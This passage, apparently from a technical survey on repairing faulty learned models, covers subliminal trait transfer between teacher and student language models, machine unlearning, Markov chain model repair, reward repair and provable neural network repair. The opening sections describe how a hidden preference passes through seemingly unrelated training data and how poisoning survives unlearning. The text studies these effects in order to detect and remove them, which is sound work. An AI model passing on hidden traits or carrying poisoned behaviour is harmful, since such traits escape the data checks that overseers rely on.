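Gisler and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary sentences. The teacher, instructed to love a particular animal, paraphrased 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. A second model scored how faithful each paraphrase was, and only those scoring above 0.95 stayed in the training set. Students still chose their teacher's animal more often than students trained on paraphrases from a teacher without such instructions, by 19.1 points for dolphins and 11.1 points for eagles. The effects for elephants and wolves were about two to three points, and the effect for owls was not statistically significant.

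In a second test, a teacher model meant to prefer dolphins paraphrased sentences that attacked dolphins. The student model's preference for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points, even though a filter for praise of dolphins would have removed nothing from the data.

Data repair is difficult here because no small group of records seems to carry the trait. If each of 10,000 records adds a little, deleting the most influential hundred changes little. Two other repairs may still work. Gisler and colleagues suggest tracking which model wrote the data and testing that model directly, much as one might test sensor records by device. If that model has the trait, an engineer could discard everything it produced. The other repair masks individual tokens. In number lists, the trait travels mainly through the few positions where the teacher's choice depends on its bias. Schrodi and colleagues, cited in *Subliminal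 Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026), removed the effect by masking those positions during training. However, finding the positions requires knowing what the teacher would have written without the bias.

Later studies disagree on how robust the effect is. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) found meaningful transfer from an instructed teacher in only one of four models, and none for a more complex belief such as "AI is superior to humans".

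Nief and colleagues trace the effect to *LoRA*, a common shortcut in fine-tuning that leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to each weight matrix. The *rank* of the addition limits how many independent directions of change it can contain. They found the strongest transfer at medium ranks and none when they fine-tuned all the weights. Transfer also depended on the instructions at the start of the prompt. In one test, a student mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when it was trained and tested under the same opening instructions, but in only 0.9% when the instructions differed, below the original model's 8.9%.

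Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) reply in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that the medium-rank peak came from the experimental setup. The best learning rate, or step size, depends on the rank, and when they tuned it separately for each rank, transfer fell steadily as the rank rose. With 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, a student with a rank-1 addition named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student with all its weights fine-tuned.

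They think LoRA matters because it restricts how far training can change the model, and that it isn't essential because other restrictions have the same effect. With 10,000 lists, a rank-256 student hardly picked up the preference. With a penalty on large changes, it did so about as strongly as an unpenalised rank-8 student, or more so. More distinct training examples also strengthened the transfer, though fine-tuning all the weights needed orders of magnitude more lists than a rank-2 addition did.

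For each student model, Feng and colleagues report results at the learning rate that gave the strongest transfer while keeping its answers coherent, so an engineer who tunes for other goals may see less transfer. Both groups agree that full fine-tuning on data sets of this size doesn't pass on the trait. Whether the number lists are harmful therefore depends on the training method, and an engineer who approves a data set for full fine-tuning has to test it again before using LoRA.

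### Checking each example with a formal engine

*CaDO* does not need to search for influential examples because a program can compute the correct answer to each of its questions. One question is whether citrus fruit lowers the risk of scurvy, given that the risk is 82% for patients who eat none and 37% for those who do. The difference is 0.37 − 0.82 = −0.45, so the answer is yes, and a stored label of "no" is wrong regardless of its effect on a model.

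A language model translates the question into a formal query three times, without seeing the label. A causal engine, a program that applies the rules of causal inference, then computes the answer. CaDO changes a label only if all three translations agree, the engine's answer is exact, and two further checks support the translation. Otherwise the example stays unresolved, and CaDO usually deletes it.

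To test the system, its developers planted errors in 30% of the examples in three data sets. They also removed some questions of certain types and skewed the labels of other types. *Precision* is the share of flagged examples that were defective, and *recall* is the share of defective examples that the method flagged. The lower half of the table shows the test accuracy of the language model Qwen3-4B after fine-tuning on each version of the data.

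| | CLadder | CauGym | Corr2Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision of flags | 95.0% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Recall of flags | 74.0% | 90.8% | 100% |
| Accuracy, corrupted data | 76.1% | 35.6% | 88.6% |
| Accuracy, best rival cleaning method | 89.9% | 35.8% | 91.6% |
| Accuracy, CaDO | 94.4% | 38.0% | 95.6% |
| Accuracy, clean data | 96.7% | 39.4% | 97.1% |

The developers repeated this with five other models. CaDO beat the best rival significantly in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and data set. The differences on CauGym are small because it requires answers to four decimal places, so scores depend mostly on the model's arithmetic.

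On CLadder, deletion could not supply the questions missing from the training data. The best rival method deleted so many examples that only 3.0% of the remaining labels were wrong, but it also lost 305 correct examples. CaDO left 7.6% wrong and still produced the better model. It had corrected 508 defective examples instead of discarding them and added 1,382 new ones with computed answers. Without the additions, its accuracy fell by 4.9 points, slightly more than its lead over the rival. On one type of question that the developers had thinned out, accuracy was 29.3% with the corrupted data, 53.5% with CaDO's repairs alone and 91.8% with the additions.

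The developers also tried choosing the repair plan by retraining, as a data-repair search would. They fine-tuned a model on the output of each candidate plan and kept the plan with the highest score. This never did significantly better than CaDO's fixed rules. On CLadder, the scores of repeated fine-tuning runs on half the data had a standard deviation of about 2.9 points. All the reasonable plans scored within about one point of each other, so which of them came out highest in a search would depend mostly on chance.

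CaDO did not significantly change accuracy on the original data sets, which had no planted errors, possibly because these sets contain few errors. The method also needs questions whose answers follow from the text by known rules. No engine can compute, for example, whether a driving record is true or whether a web page will make a model dangerous.

### Unlearning instead of retraining

If retraining takes too much compute, an engineer can try *machine unlearning*, which means changing the trained model so that it resembles the one retraining would have produced. For linear models, a single calculation can come very close to the retrained model, as the braking line y = bx illustrates.

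The log of ten sound records and two faulty ones gave b = 0.905. Deleting the faulty records leaves ten records with x = 1 and y = −1. At the old value of b, half the sum of their squared errors has the gradient

Σx(bx − y) = 10 × (0.905 + 1) = 19.05,

and its second derivative is Σx² = 10. A *Newton step* subtracts the gradient divided by the second derivative:

b = 0.905 − 19.05/10 = −1.

Once the engineer knows which records to delete, masking doesn't mislead the Newton step because, unlike the influence function, it uses the curvature of the loss on the remaining data.

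In linear regression with squared errors, one Newton step gives exactly the retrained model. In logistic regression, it leaves a small error, which might reveal something about the deleted records. In *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models*, Guo, Goldstein and colleagues (2020) hide this error by adding random noise to the training objective from the start. They can then guarantee that, for any set of possible models, the chance that unlearning produces a model in that set is at most e^ε times the chance that retraining does. A looser version also allows a small extra probability. If the errors from many deletions add up to more than the noise can hide, the engineer has to retrain.

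A guarantee of this form carries over to a specification. If retraining with the noise produces a model that violates the specification 1% of the time, and ε is 0.1, then unlearning produces one at most 1% × e^0.1, or about 1.1%, of the time. For a single model, though, the engineer can check the specification directly on the new parameters. Certified removal was designed for people who want their data erased. In data repair, getting a good model matters more than closely matching the retrained one.

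These bounds rely on a convex objective, which deep networks don't have. Bourtoule and colleagues (2021) proposed an alternative that works for any learner. The engineer trains separate models on separate parts, or *shards*, of the data, as in the voting defence against poisoning. To delete a record, the engineer retrains only the model trained on its shard. With 20 equal shards, one deletion takes a twentieth of the computation of full training.

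Sharding quickly saves less retraining as more records are deleted. Deleting four random records from data split into 20 shards means retraining 3.7 shards on average, and deleting a hundred means retraining 19.9. A filter that drops 8% of all documents would affect every shard. Sorting the data into shards by source helps, because an engineer who distrusts one sensor then has to retrain only the shard that holds its records.

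Other methods alter the trained network directly. *PRUNE* (2025) searches for the smallest patch that makes a network forget a given data point, with a guarantee for that point. To remove many points, it patches the network for a few representative ones, one at a time. *Repairing Neural Networks by Leaving the Right Past Behind* (Tanno and colleagues, 2022) both identifies the training examples behind a failure and erases what the network learned from them.

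In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2024) tested several practical unlearning methods on poisoned image classifiers and language models. The methods failed to remove the effects of the poison, even with a fairly large computing budget.

*Corrective Machine Unlearning* (Goel et al., 2024) studies a harder and more realistic case, in which the engineer has found only some of the corrupted records. Most unlearning methods worked only if the engineer had found most of them. Retraining from scratch had the same weakness, because the undiscovered records stayed in the training set and corrupted the new model. One method, which weakens the parameters that matter most for the known bad records, had limited success when only a small share of the bad records was known. This was possible because the method isn't designed to imitate retraining, which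 reproduces the fault when some bad records remain undiscovered.

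## When is it better to change the model than the data?

Model repair changes a trained model's parameters and, unlike machine unlearning, doesn't try to match the result of retraining. It is the better choice when the records are accurate and the parameters represent something the engineer can set, such as how often a car changes lanes abruptly. If the parameters describe events the engineer can't control, changing them only makes the model's predictions wrong.

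### Changing the probabilities in a Markov chain

In the version of model repair that Bartocci and colleagues introduced in 2011, the engineer first marks some states of the chain as *controllable*. The repair can then add corrections, built from a few unknowns, to the probabilities of transitions out of those states. The corrections for each state must add up to zero so that its probabilities still add up to 1. A solver looks for values of the unknowns that satisfy the specification while minimizing a measure of the change, typically a weighted sum of the squared unknowns. The weights let the engineer penalize some changes more than others. The repair may not add or remove transitions.

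Their worked example is a way of simulating a die with a coin. The first toss chooses between the faces 1 to 3 and the faces 4 to 6. If it chooses 1 to 3, the second toss leads either to a toss that decides between 2 and 3, or to one that gives a 1 or sends the player back to the second toss. Let a be the probability that the first toss chooses 1 to 3, b the probability that the second toss leads towards the 1, and c the probability that the third toss sends the player back. Then

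Pr(1) = ab(1 − c)/(1 − bc).

With a fair coin, all three are ½ and the result is 1/6. The specification requires at most 1/8.

One repair biases only the first toss, setting a = 3/8 so that the probability of a 1 is exactly 1/8, at a cost of (1/8)² = 0.0156. If the engineer can bias all three tosses at equal cost, the lowest-cost repair is about a = 0.458, b = 0.444 and c = 0.530, with a cost of 0.0058. Both repairs also change the probabilities of other faces. Biasing the first toss alone lowers the probabilities of 2 and 3 to 1/8 and raises those of 4, 5 and 6 to 5/24. The specification constrains only the probability of a 1, so only the cost limits these side effects.

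Bartocci and colleagues also bound the difference between the original and repaired chains. If the largest correction is ε, the chains are *ε-bisimilar*, meaning that the probabilities of each next step differ by at most ε. These differences can accumulate over a long path, so the path's probability can change by more than ε, although Ghosh and colleagues describe ε as the limit on that change. For example, ten steps with probability 0.90 each have a joint probability of 0.349. If the repair raises each step to 0.91, the joint probability becomes 0.389, a change of 0.04, which is four times the largest correction.

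Sometimes no correction satisfies the requirement, as in the earlier example, where the probability starts at 2/3 and every correction raises it. The engineer then has to make other transitions controllable or change the requirement.

Approximate methods can be faster. Chen and colleagues repaired an 809-state model of a virus spreading through a network. The virus needed as few as 16 attacks on average to reach its target, and the specification required at least 20. Dividing the parameter space into regions took two minutes and produced a repair that raises two detection probabilities from 0.5 to about 0.6, with an objective value of 0.0204 (lower is better). Random sampling took less than 20 seconds and produced a repair with a value of 0.0200, but sampling can't show how close a repair is to the best one.

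In *A Greedy Approach for the Efficient Repair of Stochastic Models*, Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues change a model one state at a time. They calculate how likely each state is to lead to danger, then shift probability from a state's more dangerous successors to its safer ones. Every step reduces the danger, but the total change may be larger than necessary. In a robot model with 2,305 states, 77 steps lowered the probability of a fatal outcome from 0.159 to 0.001. In a model with about a million states, the repair stopped with the probability at 0.036, far above the target of 0.001.

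Pathak and colleagues also planted errors, which Ghosh and colleagues did not do in their data-repair studies. In a model of an anonymous messaging protocol, they changed the forwarding probability from 0.8 to 0.1 and used the correct model's result as the requirement. Repair raised the probability to between 0.80 and 0.82 in five of six versions, and to 0.64 in the sixth. The test was easy in one respect, because the method could change only the transitions that contained the error and so didn't have to find them.

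### The truck chain, repaired both ways

Suppose the engineer keeps the probability of following the truck at 0.075. A safe move and a collision then share the remaining 0.925, and the specification requires a ratio of at least 99 to 1. The smallest repair raises the safe probability from 0.900 to 0.91575 and lowers the collision probability from 0.025 to 0.00925. (Rounding these to 0.9158 and 0.0093 gives 0.98995, which fails.)

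If the engineer lets all three probabilities change and minimises the sum of their squared changes, the cheapest repair is different:

| Chain | Safe | Follows | Collides | Eventually safe | Log less probable than under the trained chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 0.9000 | 0.0750 | 0.0250 | 0.973 | – |
| Model repair, following fixed | 0.91575 | 0.0750 | 0.00925 | 0.990 | 6 times |
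| Model repair, all three free | 0.9080 | 0.0828 | 0.0092 | 0.990 | 7 times |
| Four collisions deleted | 0.9184 | 0.0765 | 0.0051 | 0.994 | 55 times |

When all three can vary, about half of the probability taken from collisions goes to following the truck, so the smallest repair makes the car tailgate more. The specification allows this because following only delays the outcome. Both model repairs fit the original log better than the data repair because they can meet the threshold exactly, whereas deleting whole records overshoots it.

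If the chain describes the road accurately and all five collisions happened, we should expect 270 collisions in 10,000 completed encounters, and every repair in the table is wrong. The chain with fixed following predicts 100, and the chain retrained after four deletions predicts 55.

If the chain is a controller, the engineer can't set the collision probability directly, because the car doesn't choose whether to collide. In the earlier example, the car made an abrupt lane change in 10% of its decisions, and a quarter of those ended in a collision. Model repair can handle this if the chain has separate states for the manoeuvre and its outcome, so that the engineer can make only the choice of manoeuvre controllable and keep the one-in-four risk fixed. Reducing abrupt lane changes from 10% to 3.7% of decisions, in favour of ordinary safe ones, raises the real car's chance of reaching safety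 to 0.99. The smallest data repair, which deleted four collisions, raised it only to 0.978.

Bartocci and colleagues give another example in which the repaired number is a setting that someone can change. In an attack on the internet's address system, an intruder tries to make a server store a forged address. The server can defend itself by choosing a random port for each request, which the intruder must then guess. The researchers used model repair to calculate how many ports the server needs to keep the attack's success rate at or below 5%. It ranged from 5 ports when the server makes one request to 47 when it makes ten. An administrator can configure the server to use that many ports, whereas deleting records of successful attacks would leave the server just as exposed. The calculation took 0.4 seconds for the smallest model, with 10 states, and almost nine hours for the largest, with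 14,992.

### What each repair can reach, and how long it lasts

Model repair can set values that no subset of the log supports, while deleting records can only change the relative weight of what the log contains. Suppose the log has just two records of braking on ice, one safe and one ending in a collision. Depending on which records are kept, the estimated collision probability is 0, ½ or 1. Model repair could set it to 0.01, but the two records provide no evidence for that number.

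Deleting training data can remove a transition from the model entirely, which Bartocci and colleagues do not allow in model repair. Dropping all five collision records, for example, gives collisions zero probability in the retrained truck chain. The ban on removing transitions prevents an engineer from meeting a safety requirement by making collisions impossible in the model.

Neither deletion nor standard model repair can add behaviour that the log lacks. The engineer has to collect new records or write the missing transition into the model by hand.

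A model repair is lost the next time someone retrains on the log, because the log still contains every record. A data repair lasts longer, but new data can undo it. Suppose 200 more records arrive in the same proportions as the first 200. The repaired log then holds 360 safe records and six collisions, and the retrained chain reaches safety with probability 360/366, or 0.984. The chain fails the specification again, and the engineer has to decide whether to delete the new collisions too.

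### When the records are right and the reward is wrong

Ghosh and colleagues illustrate reward repair with a car overtaking a van. The road has five positions in the right lane, S0 to S4, and five in the left lane, S5 to S9. The van is at S2, and the car has to return to the right lane by S4. An eleventh state stands for leaving the road or returning too late. In the only expert demonstration, the car drives forward to S1, changes to the left lane, passes the van and returns.

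The learner uses *inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from demonstrations. The reward of each state is a weighted sum of three features: its lane (with a learned weight of 0.38), its distance from the nearest unsafe state (0.29), and whether it is the goal (1.21). With these weights, the best action at S1 is to drive straight into the van. The repair searches for the smallest change in the weights that makes changing lanes at S1 more valuable than driving on, counting all the rewards that follow. Raising the weight on distance from 0.29 to 0.39 is enough.

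Data repair would have nothing to delete here because the only demonstration is safe. The fault is in the reward the learner inferred from it.

However, the constraint compares only two actions in a single state. Both the original and the repaired policy change lanes at S0, so a car that starts there never reaches S1 if every action works as intended. The repair therefore helps only a car that gets to S1 some other way.

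Ghosh and colleagues also describe a more general method, which reduces the probability of entire trajectories that break a rule. It multiplies a trajectory's probability by e^(−λ) for each violation, then rescales all the probabilities to sum to 1. With λ = 5, the probability of a trajectory with one violation falls by more than 99% relative to trajectories with none. The method then estimates new rewards from the adjusted probabilities. A reward with only three weights may not reproduce those probabilities exactly, so the engineer still has to check the resulting policy.

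### Repairing a neural network with a proof

A neural network's weights rarely have individual meanings, so an engineer can't select controllable ones as easily as in a Markov chain. Some repairs still come with a proof. Take the small braking network from earlier:

h₁ = max(0, d), h₂ = max(0, d − 10), y = 3 − 0.2h₁ + 0.2h₂.

Its braking force y is at least 1 at every distance d from 0 to 20 metres. Suppose the engineer now requires at least 1.5. The force follows one straight line from 0 to 10 metres and another from 10 to 20, so its lowest value must be at 0, 10 or 20. If the repaired output is k + uh₁ + wh₂, the requirement comes down to three inequalities:

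k ≥ 1.5, k + 10u ≥ 1.5, k + 20u + 10w ≥ 1.5.

All three are linear in the unknowns, so we can find the smallest total change by solving a *linear programme*, a standard kind of optimisation problem that can be solved efficiently. This change raises u from −0.2 to −0.15 and leaves the rest unchanged. The network then brakes with a force of at least 1.5 at every distance in the range.

The proof doesn't cover distances beyond 20 metres. At 40 metres, the braking force has risen from 1 to 3, so the car brakes hard for a distant truck. The engineer can prevent this by also requiring that the force never increase with distance beyond 10 metres. Meeting that requirement takes a second change, which lowers w from 0.2 to 0.15.

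This works because only the last layer changes. Changing an earlier layer can move the point where the two lines meet, and the output is then no longer linear in the weights. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization* that *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Sotoudeh and Thakur, 2021) introduced an architecture that reduces the repair to a linear programme. They add that such formal methods often struggle with larger networks and may work only with certain activation functions or properties.

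Later methods offer different guarantees. REASSURE, which *PRUNE* (2025) describes as sound and complete, adds a patch network for the regions that contain faulty inputs. *WARP* (2026) changes one layer of a Transformer, the kind of network behind language models, to correct a chosen set of examples while keeping the predictions for another set. Its guarantee covers each repaired example individually, so it does not extend to a slightly reworded sentence. The more examples need correcting, the more likely it is that no change satisfies all the constraints.

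*Certified Mechanistic Edits* (2026) covers every input in a specified range, but only for networks with one hidden layer. Its certificates also assume exact arithmetic, so they don't account for the rounding that computers do.

When a car brakes, each braking decision affects the distance at which it makes the next one. Proving that the braking force is right at each distance therefore doesn't prove that the car stays safe. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (2026) presents ReachECO, which accounts for this. When a safety proof fails, ReachECO computes which future states the controller's actions could lead to and uses them to constrain the repair. The procedure always terminates, and an exhaustive version is complete relative to its approximation of how the system moves. It needs a lot of computation when it has to look many steps ahead, and a very unsafe controller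 may need many patches.

Finding the smallest change to a network is also hard in theory. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers the problem of deciding whether changing at most k parameters can make a network meet a specification for all permitted inputs. A solver has to search for a change and then check that no permitted input still violates the specification. If the changed parameters can take only finitely many values, the problem is in Σ₂ᵖ, a complexity class that includes all of NP. The paper conjectures that the problem is among the hardest in that class.

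### Building the requirement into training

Engineers can also include the specification in training, so that the learner never returns a model that violates it. For the truck, the learner still maximises

p_safe^180 · p_follow^15 · p_crash^5,

but now also has to keep p_safe at 99 times p_crash or more. At the best solution, the ratio is exactly 99 to 1. If m is the sum of p_safe and p_crash, the product is proportional to m^185 · (1 − m)^15, which is largest at m = 185/200 = 0.925. The result is 0.91575, 0.075 and 0.00925, the same chain as the model repair with following fixed. Of all the chains that meet the specification, this one fits the log best.

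Unlike a model repair, the constraint applies every time someone retrains the model. But it doesn't correct for false records. If four of the five collisions were sensor errors, the correct collision share among completed encounters would be 1/185, or 0.54%, but the constrained learner would still estimate 1%.

A penalty for violations is often easier to add to training than a strict constraint, but it may be too weak. Suppose q is the share of completed encounters that end in a collision, and the penalty adds μ(q − 0.01) to the negative log-likelihood whenever q is above 0.01. With μ = 100, training settles at q = 0.0177 and the chain reaches safety with probability 0.982, so it fails the specification. The chain passes only when μ is raised to about 318.

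In 2018, Ghosh and colleagues listed earlier methods that built other constraints into training, such as monotonicity, ordering in time and limits on size. They knew of none that used temporal logic. They also cite a method for decision processes that limits the expected total of an extra cost instead of enforcing a logical formula, and work that uses different techniques from theirs to make one type of decision process satisfy PCTL formulas.

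Enforcing a requirement on a neural network's training examples does not guarantee that the network will meet it on the inputs between them. For that, the engineer needs either a proof for the finished network or a model class that guarantees the property, such as networks built with the monotone layers described earlier.

### How fixes compare in practice

The closest experimental comparison is *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025). It tests 16 methods on five data sets, but the aim is to correct image classifiers' wrong predictions rather than satisfy a logical formula. Its "model-level" methods retrain or fine-tune the whole network, mostly on extra or specially selected images, so they are closer to changing the data than to repairing the model. None of them searches for bad training examples to delete.

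| What the method changes | Errors corrected | Correct predictions broken | Relative change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole network, by retraining or fine-tuning | 14.8% | 1.9% | +0.17% |
| Selected layers | 6.0% | 0.9% | −0.50% |
| Selected neurons | 7.3% | 1.7% | −1.01% |

"Errors corrected" is a share of the original network's errors on test images, while "correct predictions broken" is a share of all test images. On one data set, a method called Editable Training corrected 36% of the errors but broke the predictions for 12% of all images. The original network was wrong about a third of the time, so the corrected errors also made up about 12% of all images, and the gains and losses almost cancelled out.

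The averages in the table, where retraining looks best, are skewed in its favour. Of the 80 combinations of 16 methods and five data sets, You and colleagues analysed 63. The excluded ones include five in which a whole-network method lowered accuracy by more than 10%. Neither method that changes selected layers worked on ImageNet, the largest data set, so the averages also cover different tasks for different methods.

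Only 11 of the 63 combinations corrected more than 5% of the errors without lowering accuracy, and ten of those 11 used whole-network methods. Results were worse for larger networks. A method called Apricot corrected over 70% of the errors of a small digit classifier but only 2.6% of those of a larger network, and on ImageNet it lowered accuracy by more than 10%. It also took nearly 14 hours on the digits, while one method that changes selected layers took 17 seconds.

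A company may care more about preserving correct predictions than about fixing wrong ones. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at Fujitsu, with 10,186 images, to repair a classifier of car images without breaking any correct prediction in the group of images under repair. The method looks for weights that affect the wrong predictions but not the correct ones, then searches for new values, scoring them higher for each prediction they correct and lower for each one they break.

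The experiments tested 66 settings, ten times each. For partly hidden cars, the repairs kept overall accuracy from falling but still made some correct predictions wrong. For images that show the front or back of a car, one repair caused no new errors in the test data, but the gain in accuracy was small. Repairs that caused no new errors in either the training or test data corrected very few mistakes, sometimes one or none. The search for settings was done by hand, so the best test result may overstate how well the method would work on new images.

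Sun and colleagues report better results from first locating the neurons that contribute most to a fault and then searching for new weights for them. Accuracy typically fell by less than 2%. However, in their explanatory example, they find the neurons behind a backdoor by comparing the faulty network with a clean one, and an engineer who had the clean network could use it instead.

Ordinary retraining may be enough for some networks. In *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (2026), a language model removed all 16 detected flaws from faulty networks by editing their weights directly, usually changing a few parameters. Fourteen of the edits broke no correct decision among about 420,000 test requests. Fine-tuning also repaired every network, using 0.6 seconds of computing time per run.

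### Matching the repair to the cause

A repair can succeed without addressing the cause of the failure, and sometimes the cause is the type of model. The truck chain assumes that the risk stays the same however long the car follows the truck. Suppose the log in fact breaks down as follows:

| Decision | Safe | Follows | Collides |
|---|---|---|---|
| On first reaching the truck | 169 | 15 | 1 |
| After following it | 11 | 0 | 4 |

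The totals are the same as before, so the three-state chain is unchanged, and changing how often the car follows the truck does not affect its result. A chain with separate states for "just arrived" and "has been following" shows that four of the five collisions happened after following. The engineer can then meet the specification by lowering the probability of following from 8.1% to about 1.6%, without deleting a record or altering any measured risk.

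Ghosh and colleagues choose between repairs by trying one and moving on if it fails. It would be better to look for the cause first:

| Cause of the failure | Example | Suitable repair |
|---|---|---|
| Bad records | A faulty sensor logged false collisions | Confirm the fault, correct or drop the affected records, and retrain |
| Missing cases | The log contains no driving on ice | Collect new records and retrain |
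| Unwanted behaviour, correctly recorded | Drivers in the log often change lanes abruptly | Change how often the controller chooses the manoeuvre, or delete demonstrations of it regardless of outcome |
| Wrong objective | The expert drove safely, but the inferred reward favours hitting the van | Repair the reward, or constrain the policy during training |
| Unsuitable model class | The chain ignores how long the car has been following | Add states or choose another type of model, then retrain |
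| Wrong specification | "Eventually safe" lets the car follow the truck for an hour | Rewrite the specification, for instance with a time limit |
| Real danger, correctly predicted | All five collisions happened, and the chain only describes the road | Keep the model and change the car |
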